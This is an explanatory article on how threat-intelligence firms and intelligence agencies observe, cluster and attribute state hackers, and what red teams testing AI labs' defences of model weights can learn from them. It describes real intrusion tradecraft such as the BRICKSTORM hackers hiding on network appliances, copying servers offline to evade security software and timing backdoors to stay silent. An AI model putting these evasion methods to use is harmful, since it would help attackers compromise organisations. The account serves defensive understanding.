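# What Security Firms and Intelligence Agencies Know About State Hackers, and What Testers of AI Labs Can Be Told

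## What does it mean to know more about state hackers?

State hackers break into computer systems for a government. Some are intelligence officers or soldiers, and others work for private contractors. They steal documents and read other people's email, and some prepare to damage the systems they have entered. Because they try to hide, outsiders learn about them mostly from security firms and intelligence agencies.

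Threat-intelligence firms, such as CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Google's subsidiary Mandiant, collect and analyse information about attackers and usually sell it. They see attacks from the victims' side, and much of what they know comes from telemetry, the activity records that their software continuously sends back from customers' machines and accounts. They also learn from incident response, which means investigating and cleaning up a break-in at the victim's request. Intelligence agencies such as the US National Security Agency (NSA) observe the hackers' side through signals intelligence, which they gather by intercepting communications or entering foreign computer systems, including the hackers' own.

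Whether security firms or intelligence agencies know more about state hackers has become a practical question for the companies that build advanced AI. These companies, or labs, hold model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model. To test whether a lab could keep its weights from a foreign government, testers have to imitate that government's hackers, and they have to learn from a firm or an agency how those hackers behave. But "knowing more" can mean several things, which are easiest to separate by following a single break-in.

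### One intrusion from order to delivery

In this invented case, an officer in a foreign security ministry wants the engineering files of a company that makes gas turbines, and offers a contractor a fixed price to get them.

Real contractors work in a similar way, though less neatly. In March 2025 US prosecutors unsealed charges against eight employees of the Chinese company i-Soon and two police officers who, according to the FBI, directed some of its work. The company dealt with at least 43 bureaus of China's police and state security ministries. Its hackers also broke into systems on their own initiative and then looked for a buyer, according to a US government account reproduced by the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center. They charged between $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox, The Record reported. Some intrusions therefore begin without an order, so even a perfect wiretap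 on the ministry would not reveal them when they start.

In the turbine case, the contractor starts work after receiving an order. A programmer adapts some malware. A colleague rents servers in two countries under false names and registers a web domain that looks like that of one of the turbine maker's suppliers. None of this has touched the victim yet. In its Cyber Threat Framework, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2017), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, separated these "pre-execution actions", such as dedicating resources and creating capabilities, from the operational actions that follow.

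Then an engineer at the turbine company opens an email that seems to come from the supplier. The malware runs and connects to one of the rented machines, the control server, for instructions. Over three weeks a hacker steals an administrator's password, moves from the engineer's laptop to the central file store, and copies the drawings to the second rented server. The contractor collects them and hands them to the officer.

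| Stage | What a firm can observe | What an agency can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Nothing, unless documents leak | The request, if the agency intercepts the officer's messages or has entered the contractor's network |
| Malware and servers | A domain or server that resembles those in earlier intrusions | The hackers setting up, if the agency is already watching them |
| Entry | The email, the malware and its first connection, if the victim is a customer | Traffic to the control server, if it crosses a link the agency monitors |
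| Activity inside the network | Commands, stolen passwords and working hours | Whatever passes through a server or computer the agency has entered |
| Delivery | Files leaving for the rented server | The onward route, and perhaps what the officer thought of the drawings |

Neither observer can count on seeing any of this. What the firm sees depends on who its customers are and whether a victim asks it to investigate. Timo Steffens, a security researcher who wrote a book on attribution, told Lindsey O'Donnell-Welch in an interview that security companies have hundreds of thousands of sensors on machines around the world, and that on-site incident work can yield a "treasure trove" of data. Unlike firms, governments can seize a control server at home, ask foreign police to seize one abroad, and in some cases watch internet traffic.

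What the NSA can see depends partly on where hackers rent their servers. If the contractor's second machine is in Virginia, the agency may not see it. General Paul Nakasone, then head of the NSA, told senators in March 2021 that foreign hackers knew they could use American infrastructure and that this left a "blind spot". The Record quoted him as saying that the problem was more in seeing the dots than in connecting them. "We only see part of the picture," said Morgan Adamski, who ran the agency's centre for working with companies, in a statement from the NSA (2021).

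### From traces to a name

Investigators of the turbine theft would start with indicators, the technical traces of an attacker: the false supplier's domain, the control server's internet address, and the fingerprint of the malware file. Indicators are easy to share and search for, but the contractor can replace all three in an afternoon. A technique is a way of carrying out one step of an intrusion, such as this hacker's method of stealing administrators' passwords. It lasts longer than an indicator because changing it means learning to work differently.

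When traces from several intrusions match, analysts group them into an activity cluster, which they can do without knowing who is responsible. Attribution means identifying the people, organisation or state responsible. Steffens divides the process into four phases: collect, cluster, charge and communicate. In his experience clustering is the hard part, although the public cares most about "charge", the naming of a culprit. Security companies seldom disagree about the country, but they do argue over whether a given server or piece of malware belongs to one group or another.

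They have good reason to argue, because programmers take their tools with them when they change employers, and many attackers use freely available hacking software, which doesn't identify them. MITRE, a US non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of hacker groups and their techniques, warns that one organisation's definition of a group may only partly overlap with another's. Researchers tracked i-Soon under at least three names: Aquatic Panda, RedHotel and Charcoal Typhoon.

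Even a single company can have two names for the same group. Mandiant and another Google team kept separate lists, so one Russian group was both APT28 and FROZENLAKE until the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) renamed it LAKE RELIC. Google still labels new clusters "UNC", for uncategorized. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, likewise classifies activity first as a cluster and then as a temporary group before giving it a formal name.

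Government investigators start from much the same evidence as security firms. The Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* describes how they examine the attackers' techniques, malware and servers, then add analysis of motive and information from sources other than the victim. Steffens notes that police want to identify individuals because they are building a case, whereas a firm is usually satisfied with identifying the country. For a firm, attribution is mostly a by-product of improving its detection software.

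Counting named groups is a poor way to compare how much organizations know about state hackers. A firm with 200 names on its list may have seen more than a firm with 100, or it may divide the same activity into smaller clusters.

### Five yardsticks

The turbine case suggests five better measures.

- Number of operations seen. The theft is one of many jobs the contractor does in a year. How many of them does each observer notice at all? The total is unknown, so any percentage rests on an estimate.
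- Detail of techniques. An observer may know that a theft took place, or may know the exact commands, in order, with the mistakes left in.
- Earliness of warning. Noticing the false domain a week before the email arrives could save the drawings. Finding the malware a year later can't.
- Identity of the hackers. This runs from "probably this country" to the name of the person at the keyboard.
- Knowledge of orders and plans. Why turbines, who asked, and what does the ministry want next?

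A security firm with software on the turbine maker's machines should learn a lot about the hackers' techniques, and the more customers it has, the more operations it will see. An intelligence agency reading the officer's messages should learn a lot about who the hackers are and what they were ordered to do. Either could learn of the operation first. The agency might read the order before anyone has acted on it, but if it has no access to this contractor, the first warning will come from the firm's alert on the engineer's laptop.

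An observer can therefore be well informed and still miss a major operation. In February 2020 Nakasone told a private dinner of security executives that American teams were "understanding the adversary better than the adversary understands themselves". Reuters' *'Powerful tradecraft'* (2020) made the remark public that December, in an article about how foreign spies had compromised American networks. Hackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, and the security firm FireEye disclosed the breach. Nakasone's boast may have been fair as a claim about identities and plans, but it didn't indicate how many operations the agency would notice, or how soon.

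### Have governments lost a monopoly?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Statecraft and Strategy Under the Eroding Monopoly of Cyber Intelligence* argues that governments are no longer the only ones with extensive knowledge of state hackers, because large security firms have so much access. These firms can look into hundreds of thousands of client computers. They also monitor the networks of critical infrastructure, which the US government divides into sixteen sectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is supposed to help defend those sectors, cannot directly see the systems and logs that the firms use, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. A government may buy a firm's intelligence or benefit from it, but the firm owns it. Sometimes a government and a firm study different parts of the same attack without telling each other, and sometimes the government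 does not know what a firm has found.

The second half of the argument is about publicity. A government may want to keep a discovery quiet to protect its sources or avoid pressure to retaliate, but a firm wins customers by announcing one. Firms can therefore force a government to go public, and the article uses SolarWinds to raise the question of how long officials would have waited if the firm had stayed silent. *The Role of Private Sector Intelligence in a Divided World*, from the think tank RUSI, similarly treats a company's naming of a foreign state's hackers as a kind of political act once carried out mainly by governments.

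The Council on Foreign Relations concedes that nobody can know precisely how much information the firms hold compared with the agencies. It infers that the firms must be formidable contributors because officials constantly ask for more sharing. That inference is sound but limited. An agency that keeps asking for firms' data must lack some of it, so the agencies have no monopoly, but the same agency could still be ahead on all five yardsticks.

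Officials support the modest version of the claim. Tonya Ugoretz, who directed the US government's centre for combining cyber intelligence, told The Cipher Brief that the government "doesn't have a monopoly on threat intelligence in this space". In CyberScoop's *'No guns, no guards, no gates.'*, Adamski credited security companies with "great apertures" on networks worldwide. Adamski's job was to maintain good relations with companies, so some flattery is to be expected, but Nakasone's testimony about the blind spot supports the same claim even though it reflected badly on his agency.

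On the firms' side, the Google Threat Intelligence Group makes a similar concession. It cautions that no two organisations have exactly the same visibility, so like-for-like comparisons of hacker groups are rarely possible. If that is true of two companies that both publish their findings, comparing a company with an agency that publishes little is even harder.

Secrecy also distorts the public record. US agencies often avoid naming foreign hackers for fear of exposing how they monitor them, and have been happy to let companies name them first, according to another article from the Council on Foreign Relations. Anyone who counts published discoveries will therefore credit firms with some things that an agency already knew. Steffens mentions that firms also hold back some data sources and methods of analysis for some time. People have often moved between the agencies and the firms and brought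 their know-how with them, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *How private intelligence companies became the new spymasters*.

### What a tester of an AI lab needs

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to state hackers. The reviews placed both companies at or just below level 3 on a five-level scale from the research institute RAND, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Level 3 is meant to keep out criminal gangs, while levels 4 and 5 are meant to keep out states. Reuters could not verify the report, and Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Anthropic had already stated in its August risk report that its safeguards did not cover state attackers who use chains of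 previously unknown software flaws.

Anthropic's objection is fair, and it is also an argument for testing. Testers attack an organisation's systems, with its permission, to measure their security. A team of testers is called a red team. Testers with access could find out what an outside rating can only estimate, but their results apply to state hackers only if the testers attack as state hackers would.

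The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights as of December 2025, so testers have to borrow from intrusions against other targets, like the invented turbine maker. Of the yardsticks, detailed knowledge of techniques matters most, because testers can re-enact them. Knowledge of plans helps them decide how patient and well funded the imagined attacker should be, while the name of the person at the keyboard hardly matters.

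Level 5, the top of the scale, is harder to test. It is meant to withstand priority operations by the most capable institutions in the world. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes their expertise as "years ahead of the public state of the art". A tester who has only published reports to work from will tend to rehearse these attackers' older methods, and only the ones that somebody detected.

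How much a tester can learn beyond published reports depends a good deal on who employs them. A lab's own testers know its systems best and can read its logs, but they learn about break-ins elsewhere only from what the lab buys or receives. Testers at a commercial security firm may work near analysts who recently cleaned up a real intrusion, but the files from that case belong to another customer and are covered by a confidentiality agreement. Government testers can hold a clearance, which is official permission to receive classified information, so they might be able to read what an agency took from the hackers' own machines. They would then have to explain their findings to lab engineers who may not have a clearance.

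## How do security firms find state hackers, and what do they miss?

Security firms find state hackers in five main ways. They clean up break-ins, run monitoring software on customers' machines, keep logs for cloud and email services, search shared collections of malware, and study records of domains and internet traffic. The big firms do most of these, but each is best at one or two, and that affects which intrusions it notices.

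### Where the evidence comes from

Incident response gives the closest view of a single intrusion. Investigators copy disks, gather whatever logs still exist, and work backwards from the machine that triggered the alarm to the one where the hackers got in. In September 2025 the security company Volexity did this for a customer with malware on its file-storage server. It found that the hackers had also infected a firewall at the contractor that managed the customer's IT. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the hackers had probably come in that way at least 18 months earlier. After the first clean-up they returned with stolen administrator passwords.

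Mandiant is strongest in this kind of work and publishes what it learns each year in its M-Trends report. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) says the company spent more than 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025. But investigators usually arrive late, and only where somebody has already noticed something and can pay for help.

CrowdStrike's strongest data comes from laptops and servers. Its customers install a small program, or sensor, that records which programs start, what those programs launch and where they connect. This is called endpoint detection and response, or EDR. Analysts can search the stored records for a trick they have only just learned about. George Kurtz, the company's chief executive, told investors in March 2026 that it correlates more than a trillion security events a day, MarketBeat reported. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), 82% of the company's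 detections in 2025 involved no malware, because attackers used real passwords and approved software. A scanner that looks only for malicious files would have missed those attacks.

Microsoft makes the operating system, runs the sign-in service and hosts the email for many organisations, so it can notice a hacker who runs nothing on the user's computer. Suppose someone steals a session token, the data that keeps a user logged in, and reads that user's mail from abroad. The same session then appears at several internet addresses far from where the user lives. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025), a Mandiant and Google report on a suspected Chinese espionage campaign, recommends searching Microsoft's mail logs for this pattern.

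Microsoft (2026) counts more than 165 trillion security signals and 5.2 billion screened emails a day, and 31 million warnings about risky accounts and sign-ins. Like the totals from Mandiant and CrowdStrike, these are the company's own figures in units it chose, so nobody can convert Microsoft's signals into CrowdStrike's events or Mandiant's hours. Most of the activity behind them is also unrelated to espionage. In the previous year, only 4% of attacks with a known motive were purely for espionage, while at least 52% were for money, according to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025).

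An article in Engelsberg Ideas describes companies like Microsoft, Google and Amazon as, in one sense, the largest signals intelligence agencies in the world. That may be true of the volume of signals they collect, but those signals come mostly from the victims' side.

Shared malware collections need no customer at all. Anyone can upload a suspicious file to VirusTotal, a website that checks it with dozens of antivirus programs and keeps a copy for researchers to search. Analysts can take the file apart and learn what it does and which control server it contacts, though often they can't tell whose machine it came from. Researchers have uncovered entire campaigns starting from such files, as Guerrero-Saade (2016), in *The ethics and perils of APT research*, describes. He was then at the Russian security company Kaspersky. (An APT, or advanced persistent threat, is the industry's term for a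 skilled and patient hacking group.)

Records of domains and traffic let analysts look for the hackers' servers instead of their victims. They can check who registered a domain and when, which internet addresses it has pointed to, and which machines respond to a scan as a known control server does. In 2021, analysts at the company Recorded Future were scanning the whole internet for control servers when they noticed security cameras in Taiwan and South Korea exchanging data with parts of India's power grid. According to Engelsberg Ideas, Chinese spies were using the cameras as relays to malware they had planted in the grid earlier. Such scanning can find victims who have never been the firm's customers.

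Firms learn the most by combining these sources. An attack that can't be seen in the email logs or the laptop records alone can become obvious when someone compares the two. Microsoft (2026) ranks this kind of comparison among the most useful things defenders can do.

### From one domain to seven victims

Suppose the contractor's hackers who attacked the invented turbine company broke into 40 organisations in the same year. Twelve are customers of the firm that investigates. At three of those twelve, the hackers stayed on equipment where the firm's sensors can't run, so the firm could have seen only nine of the victims.

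1. The turbine engineer's laptop connected to the false supplier's domain. Analysts search the telemetry of every customer for that domain and find four more victims, making five.
2. On one of the five networks the malware also contacted a second domain. Searching for that one turns up two more victims, making seven.
3. The analysts ask how much each link is worth. A domain that the hackers registered for themselves is strong evidence. An address that thousands of unrelated websites share is weak evidence.
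4. At all seven victims the hackers stole administrators' passwords in the same unusual way, so the analysts put the intrusions into one activity cluster and give it a temporary label.
5. Over the following months they study what the hackers took, when they worked and whose interests the thefts served. Once they are confident that they are looking at one organised group, they give it a permanent name.

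The firm has found 7 of the 40 victims, or 17.5%, and with its sensors it could have found at most 9, or 22.5%. It has no way of knowing that there are 40. If five of the seven are manufacturers, its analysts may conclude that the group prefers manufacturers, when the real reason is that the firm sells mainly to manufacturers.

The example is favorable to the firm because the hackers used one domain against five victims. In the BRICKSTORM samples that Mandiant recovered, Yoder and colleagues found no control domain that the hackers had used against more than one victim. If the turbine hackers had been as careful, the first search would have found no other victims, and the firm would have known of only one of the 40. To find more, it would have had to search for the hackers' technique, their odd way of stealing passwords. That kind of search takes more skill and produces more false alarms.

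Hackers also plant misleading traces. Guerrero-Saade mentions the Russian-speaking developers of the MiniDuke malware, who wrote consistently in English to hide their origin, and others who filled their code with red herrings. He thinks firms are often weak at the last step even without such deception. They hire analysts mostly from computer science, and so their analysis simplifies politics, presents hypotheses as facts, and treats each country as though it had a single mind.

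### One backdoor, several groups

Now suppose that a second firm, with different customers, finds six other victims of the same contractor through a third domain. It will give its cluster a different name. Neither firm has made a mistake, but public reports now describe one contractor as two groups.

Something like this has happened with BRICKSTORM, a backdoor, meaning malware that lets hackers return to a system whenever they like. Google links it to a cluster labelled UNC5221 and to "closely related" clusters. CrowdStrike's *Unveiling WARP PANDA* ties it to a single group, the only one the company has seen using it, but acknowledges that others in the industry suspect several. Volexity uses a third name, VerdantBamboo, for a group it says overlaps with UNC5221, Warp Panda and Microsoft's Clay Typhoon. The Hacker News reports that VerdantBamboo's tools also include a newer backdoor, which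 Google had connected in February 2026 to a separate cluster, UNC6201.

So either two Chinese teams share their tools, or Google has split one team in two, or Volexity has merged two into one. The published evidence doesn't show which is true. Yoder and colleagues write that Google currently considers UNC5221 and Silk Typhoon separate groups, although others have used the two names interchangeably.

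The disagreement is less serious than it looks for somebody who wants to imitate these hackers, because Mandiant and CrowdStrike describe much the same sequence of steps even when they name the hackers differently. It matters more to anyone estimating how many operations one group can run at a time.

### The machines that nobody watches

The BRICKSTORM hackers chose to hide in appliances, which are hard to monitor. Appliances are ready-made devices such as firewalls and gateways for remote workers. They run their own closed software, and customers usually can't install a sensor on them. Security teams often leave them off equipment lists and don't collect their logs. CrowdStrike found that 40% of the vulnerabilities that China-linked hackers exploited in 2025 were in devices at the edge of a network.

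Yoder and colleagues reconstructed the method from intrusions that Mandiant had investigated since March 2025, most notably at law firms, technology companies and suppliers of online software. In several cases the hackers put the backdoor on an appliance, where it probably captured administrators' passwords. They then used a real password to log in to vCenter, VMware's control panel for virtual machines (computers simulated in software). In at least two cases they used vCenter to copy some of the victim's most sensitive servers, including ones that hold the whole organisation's passwords.

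Those servers probably ran security software, but it never started on the copies because the hackers never switched them on. The hackers could open a copy's disk as if it were a folder, take the password database and delete the copy. In a log that Yoder and colleagues published, the copy existed for less than half an hour.

The hackers stayed hidden for 393 days on average. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), so an investigator who arrives on day 393 has logs for less than the last quarter of the intrusion. In many cases Mandiant could not determine how the hackers had got in. Some had deleted their backdoor, and investigators found it only in old backups. At one victim, the hackers installed a new copy after the investigation had started, with a timer that kept it silent for months.

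Even 393 days is probably too low. The average covers only intrusions that somebody found, so it leaves out any that are still running. If the earliest logs are gone, investigators may also have to count from the first surviving trace, which can be later than the real break-in. The Stack reported that John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, expected many organisations that looked for these hackers to find them already inside.

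Defenders can still detect hackers on an appliance, because the hackers eventually want something kept elsewhere. A firewall rarely needs to log in to a Windows server, and a sensor on the server can record it if it does. The BRICKSTORM hackers read email through applications with permission to open any mailbox in the organisation, which leaves entries in Microsoft's logs. Mandiant also released a free scanner that runs on many appliances, and customers have found the backdoor by searching their backups. All of these methods depend on somebody deciding to look, so they protect much less well than an automatic alarm.

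### What the M-Trends numbers can show

Mandiant's annual figures are the best-known measure of how long hackers go unnoticed. In 2025 the median time from break-in to discovery was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to Mandiant. For espionage it was 122 days. (North Koreans who get hired as remote IT workers under false identities also lasted a median of 122 days.)

For anyone interested in state hackers, the 122-day figure is far more useful than the overall figure of 14 days, which is close to useless. The overall figure depends heavily on criminals, especially ransomware gangs, who announce themselves because they want to be paid. It also changes with Mandiant's caseload, and the company attributes the rise from 11 to 14 days largely to the number of long espionage and North Korean cases it handled. Espionage groups rose from 8% of the clusters Mandiant saw in 2024 to 16%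 in 2025, which could mean more spying, or more victims hiring Mandiant after hearing about campaigns like BRICKSTORM. These are shares of clusters, not intrusions, and a cluster may have one victim or fifty.

The figures on who noticed first have the same weakness. The victim found the first evidence itself in 52% of investigations, an outsider told the victim in 34%, and the attackers did in 14%. State hackers hardly ever alert their victims, so the split for espionage must look different. Removing ransomware gives a rough idea of how different. Outsiders alerted 15% of ransomware victims, and ransomware made up 13% of the investigations, according to an article reposted on longform.social. Without those cases, the share alerted by outsiders rises to about 37%. The remaining cases still include a lot of ordinary crime, and the share for state hackers alone could be a good deal higher.

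In the same article, the median time to discovery was 25 days for victims who heard from an outsider and nine days for those who noticed the intrusion themselves. The outsider might be another security firm, a supplier or a government agency. The percentages don't separate these, so we can't tell from them how often an intelligence agency knew first.

### The other end of the connection

The most obvious limit is that a firm mainly sees attacks on its own customers. Microsoft ranks the countries that attackers hit most often, but it counts only its own customers, so a country where few organisations use Microsoft's services will look safer than it is. Firms can learn a little about attacks on everyone else from internet scanning and malware collections.

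Firms have a harder time seeing inside the hackers' own offices, because they can't lawfully break into the contractor's network as an intelligence agency might. Even smaller steps are legally doubtful. Malware sometimes contains the password to its own control server, and a researcher who logs in with it may be committing a crime. If the server holds stolen files, the researcher may also be in possession of stolen property. Guerrero-Saade raised both issues in 2016 and found little in the law to reassure researchers, even though common sense was on their side.

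Firms therefore infer most of what they believe about the hackers' side from what happens on the victims' side. Yoder and colleagues found that the BRICKSTORM hackers copied servers mainly between 01:00 and 10:00 Universal Time, which is 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing, but also in Singapore and Perth. CrowdStrike saw the hackers open the mailboxes of employees who worked on subjects of interest to the Chinese government, and visit a Chinese-language GitHub page from inside a victim's network. Clues like these can make a good case for which country is responsible, but they can't identify the officer who gave the order, or even show that there was one.

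### Does it matter where the firm is from?

The companies in the BRICKSTORM case are all American, and they describe suspected Chinese hackers, mostly in American networks. This could be because American firms have many American customers, which Chinese spies attack and American spies generally do not. Or the firms may come across their own government's operations and not report them.

Kaspersky, which is based in Moscow, is the usual test case. In 2015 it published research on a group it named Equation Group, and in 2023 on Operation Triangulation, a campaign against iPhones. Others have blamed both on the United States. Either explanation could account for Kaspersky's reports. Its customers may be the people American agencies spy on, and it may also find these reports safer to publish in Russia than reports on Russian spies. But Kaspersky's researchers have also discussed Russian-speaking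 hackers, as Guerrero-Saade's remarks on MiniDuke show.

The evidence that pressure affects what firms publish is better than the evidence that it affects what they find. Guerrero-Saade writes that firms drop sensitive investigations under government pressure, even when a customer has asked for the work, and that analysts avoid conclusions that desirable customers would dislike. Some firms blame the same countries with "comical predictability", partly because of the cases they choose to investigate. A firm that names a powerful state can lose public contracts, and its employees in that state may be accused of treason or lose their right to live there. All of this is the testimony of an insider whose own employer had a stake in the matter, and it doesn't show how many reports go unpublished. The bias may matter little to an American AI lab, since the hackers it worries about most are the ones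 that American firms look for.

### Researchers as intelligence brokers

Guerrero-Saade argues that researchers who study state hackers have become intelligence brokers without admitting it. He divides an intelligence agency's work into five stages: request, gather, analyse, strategize and deliver. Firms have copied the gathering and some of the analysis. But they usually start with a vague call for help or a stray file, while an agency starts with a customer's specific question. Firms also hardly strategize. An agency thinks hard about who should learn a secret and what will happen afterwards, while a firm leaves much of that decision to its sales, marketing and public relations departments.

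Firms then share their findings widely. They tell other victims, warn organisations that may be next, and finally publish a report to attract customers. An agency whose operation they have uncovered will regard each of these steps as an attack. It loses access to current targets, then to future ones, and finally the report embarrasses it in public and may contain clues to which official wanted the information. The researchers lack the legal protection and government backing that the agency's staff have, and Guerrero-Saade expected agencies to retaliate with anything from quiet pressure to blackmail.

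Guerrero-Saade's remedy is for each firm to appoint a strategist with the power to withhold findings, in some cases even from the victim that asked for the investigation. This is hard to accept, because a victim that doesn't know about the hackers can't remove them. He also describes the opposite view, common among researchers, that keeping computer systems trustworthy justifies the harm to any spy agency, legitimate or not.

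He reasoned that if firms followed his advice, they would stop publishing and sell their findings privately to a few trusted partners. Buyers would then struggle to tell good intelligence from bad, because rival researchers could no longer criticize weak reports in public. Among other things, he suggested an independent escrow service where firms would deposit coded fingerprints of their evidence. The service could compare what each firm had seen without revealing the evidence.

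Ten years later, the firms still publish. Mandiant and Google released free detection rules for BRICKSTORM, and CrowdStrike and Volexity published their own technical reports. But Guerrero-Saade had also noticed that firms held back some details from their public reports, including exactly who the victims were and the features of malware or servers that might lead to the next discovery. Those private leads are also valuable to spies. He argued that an agency that secretly got into one leading firm would learn about more foreign operations than it had the resources to uncover by itself.

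## How complete is commercial threat reporting when it is measured?

In the turbine example, the security firm found 7 of the 40 victims. A real firm doesn't know the total number of victims, so researchers have to estimate how much firms miss by comparing one firm's findings with another's, or by checking firms' reports against a list of known attacks.

### Two expensive subscriptions

Threat-intelligence firms forbid customers to share the data they buy, even with researchers, so for years academics studied mostly free sources. Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020), in *A different cup of TI?*, gained access by placing a team member as an intern at an organisation that subscribed to two of the leading firms. The intern analysed the data on the premises and shared only totals, and the team agreed not to name the firms or the customer. The data covered 2013 to 2018 and included 7,308 reports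 and 420,173 indicators. Such subscriptions cost roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year.

Both firms claimed to track the same 22 hacker groups under different names, which the team matched using a public list. On average, only 2.8% of the internet addresses, 4.0% of the domains and 2.5% of the file fingerprints for these groups appeared in both feeds. The highest address overlap for any group was 21%. When both firms listed the same indicator, the slower firm listed it more than a month later on average, though that figure is based on only 44 indicators.

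The team also compared the paid feeds with four free ones, which held 187,996 indicators for one month. Less than 1% of the paid indicators appeared in any of the free feeds. The firms had therefore found indicators that the free feeds lacked, but each had also missed nearly everything its rival had found.

The study covered two firms and one customer, who bought only some of the topics on offer. It left out a bulk feed that one firm sold separately. The 22 groups appear only as numbers, so some of them may be criminals.

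Comparing indicators is also a harsh test of what firms know about a group. As far as Mandiant could tell, the BRICKSTORM hackers never used the same control domain against more than one victim. Two firms could each investigate ten of their break-ins at different victims, learn the same techniques, and have no domains in common. The low overlap is good evidence that neither feed would let a customer block most of a group's servers, but much weaker evidence that either firm misunderstood how the group worked.

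Customers didn't seem to mind the gaps in coverage. Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 professionals in the Netherlands and Japan who worked with paid intelligence, and only half mentioned valuing coverage of relevant threats. They worried more about false alarms, which waste analysts' time, and most judged a feed by experience instead of measuring it. One exception was a team leader at a bank, who asked four firms about an advanced group the bank had encountered. One firm had nothing, and another offered a theory that the bank's evidence contradicted. After a few more trials like this, the bank kept the other two.

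The data behind these results end in 2018, and nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with paid feeds since. The closest later work is *The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026), which used a language model to extract hacker groups, victims and indicators from 13,308 public reports spanning two decades. It too found that overlap between firms is typically low. It also found that a few core firms may give a broad picture and that each further source adds less. So a customer can't expect full coverage just by subscribing to more firms.

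### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem with fish. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch some more. The fewer marked fish there are in the second catch, the more fish the lake probably holds. Their method, capture-recapture, uses the formula

N = n1 × n2 / m

where n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, m is the number of fish in both, and N is the estimated total.

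Suppose one firm lists 400 indicators for a hacker group, another lists 300, and 12 appear on both lists. The first firm has 12 of the second firm's 300, or 4%. If the second list is a fair sample of all the group's indicators, the first firm's 400 are also about 4% of the total, which would be about 10,000 (400 × 300 / 12). Together the firms list 688 different indicators, so they would be missing about 93%.

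The same calculation can be applied to the two firms that Bouwman and colleagues studied. In a sample from the second half of 2018, the firms had 44 indicators in common, which made up 13.0% of one firm's list and 1.3% of the other's. The lists must therefore have held about 340 and 3,400 indicators. The formula then gives a total of roughly 26,000 indicators, of which the two firms together would have had about 14%.

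The formula behind these totals assumes that the two catches are independent and that every fish is equally easy to catch. Neither assumption holds for security firms, so the totals can't be taken at face value.

The estimate comes out too high when the firms have different customers. Suppose the group really uses 2,000 indicators, half against manufacturers and half against banks. The first firm finds 360 of those used against manufacturers and 40 of those used against banks. The second firm works only for banks and finds 300 of the 1,000 used against them. By chance, those 300 will include about 12 of the first firm's 40. The formula again gives 10,000, five times the true number.

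Shared sources lower the estimate. Suppose the true total is 10,000, but both firms copied the same 50 indicators from a public report. Their lists would then share about 60 indicators instead of 12, and the estimate would fall to about 2,000.

Chance also affects the estimate because there are so few matches. It would have been 15,000 if the firms had shared 8 indicators and 7,500 if they had shared 16. Even a correct total would not show how many operations there were, because a single break-in may leave fifty indicators, but hackers may also use the same server for fifty break-ins. So 10,000 indicators could come from a few hundred operations or several thousand.

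An estimate of the number of hacker groups can be badly wrong when the catalogues behind it share sources. *From IOCs to Group Profiles* (Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero, 2025) compared two public catalogues, MITRE's, which had 152 groups, and a larger free one called Malpedia, which had 800, and matched 145 groups across them. The formula gives 152 × 800 / 145, or about 839 groups in the world, only about 32 more than the 807 the catalogues already list together. At best, the 839 is an estimate of how many groups have been written about, because both catalogues are built from published reports. A group that no report has described can't be in either, and a group well known enough to get into MITRE's is very likely to be in Malpedia too.

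### How one discovery turns into many

Outsiders can't easily observe how much firms copy from each other, so for *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026) wrote harmless programs that behaved suspiciously, for instance by imitating software that records keystrokes. They sent a different one to each of 30 antivirus companies, malware-analysis services and intelligence platforms. Whenever anyone ran a program, it contacted a web address unique to that run and left behind a modified copy of itself that recorded where it had been. If a second company ran the copy, the team could tell which company it had come from.

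About two thirds of the 30 analysed what they received, usually within half an hour. Only 17% passed on what they had extracted. Sharing took hours or days. One antivirus company waited about two days to pass on its sample, which then set off a burst of analysis elsewhere. Four companies acted as hubs, collecting material from others and redistributing it.

So when a dozen companies call the same file malicious, their verdicts may rest on only one or two discoveries. Galloway and colleagues warn that this resharing can make companies appear to agree independently when they don't. Detection rules are often copied too. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) covers 1,853 public collections of YARA rules, which are patterns that analysts write to recognise malware. The vast majority of the more than 8.4 million entries in these collections are duplicates.

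This can be consistent with the tiny overlap between the two paid feeds because the studies deal with different material. Files that people upload to free services spread widely, but what a firm finds on its customers' machines and sells for six figures apparently doesn't. Galloway and colleagues tested only services that anyone can use for free, a limit that the Internet Governance Project's *Beyond Borders* (2026) also mentions. Their samples imitated ordinary malware, so the results may not hold for state hackers' tools, which firms could handle more discreetly.

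### What firms see and what they publish

Firms give away some reports, sell fuller ones to subscribers, and keep other findings for customers who pay for individual protection. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) argues that the free reports are mainly advertising. If so, we would expect firms to write about clever attacks on prominent victims and to neglect activists, journalists and charities, who can't afford to become customers.

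The study covered 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the firms' reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society, and it was the main subject of just 22. Eight reports covered commercial spyware used against specific targets, although researchers had by then traced such spyware to servers in dozens of countries. When firms blamed a state for attacking civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran 88% of the time. The independent centres attributed six campaigns to those three countries and 11 to others, including Ethiopia and Mexico.

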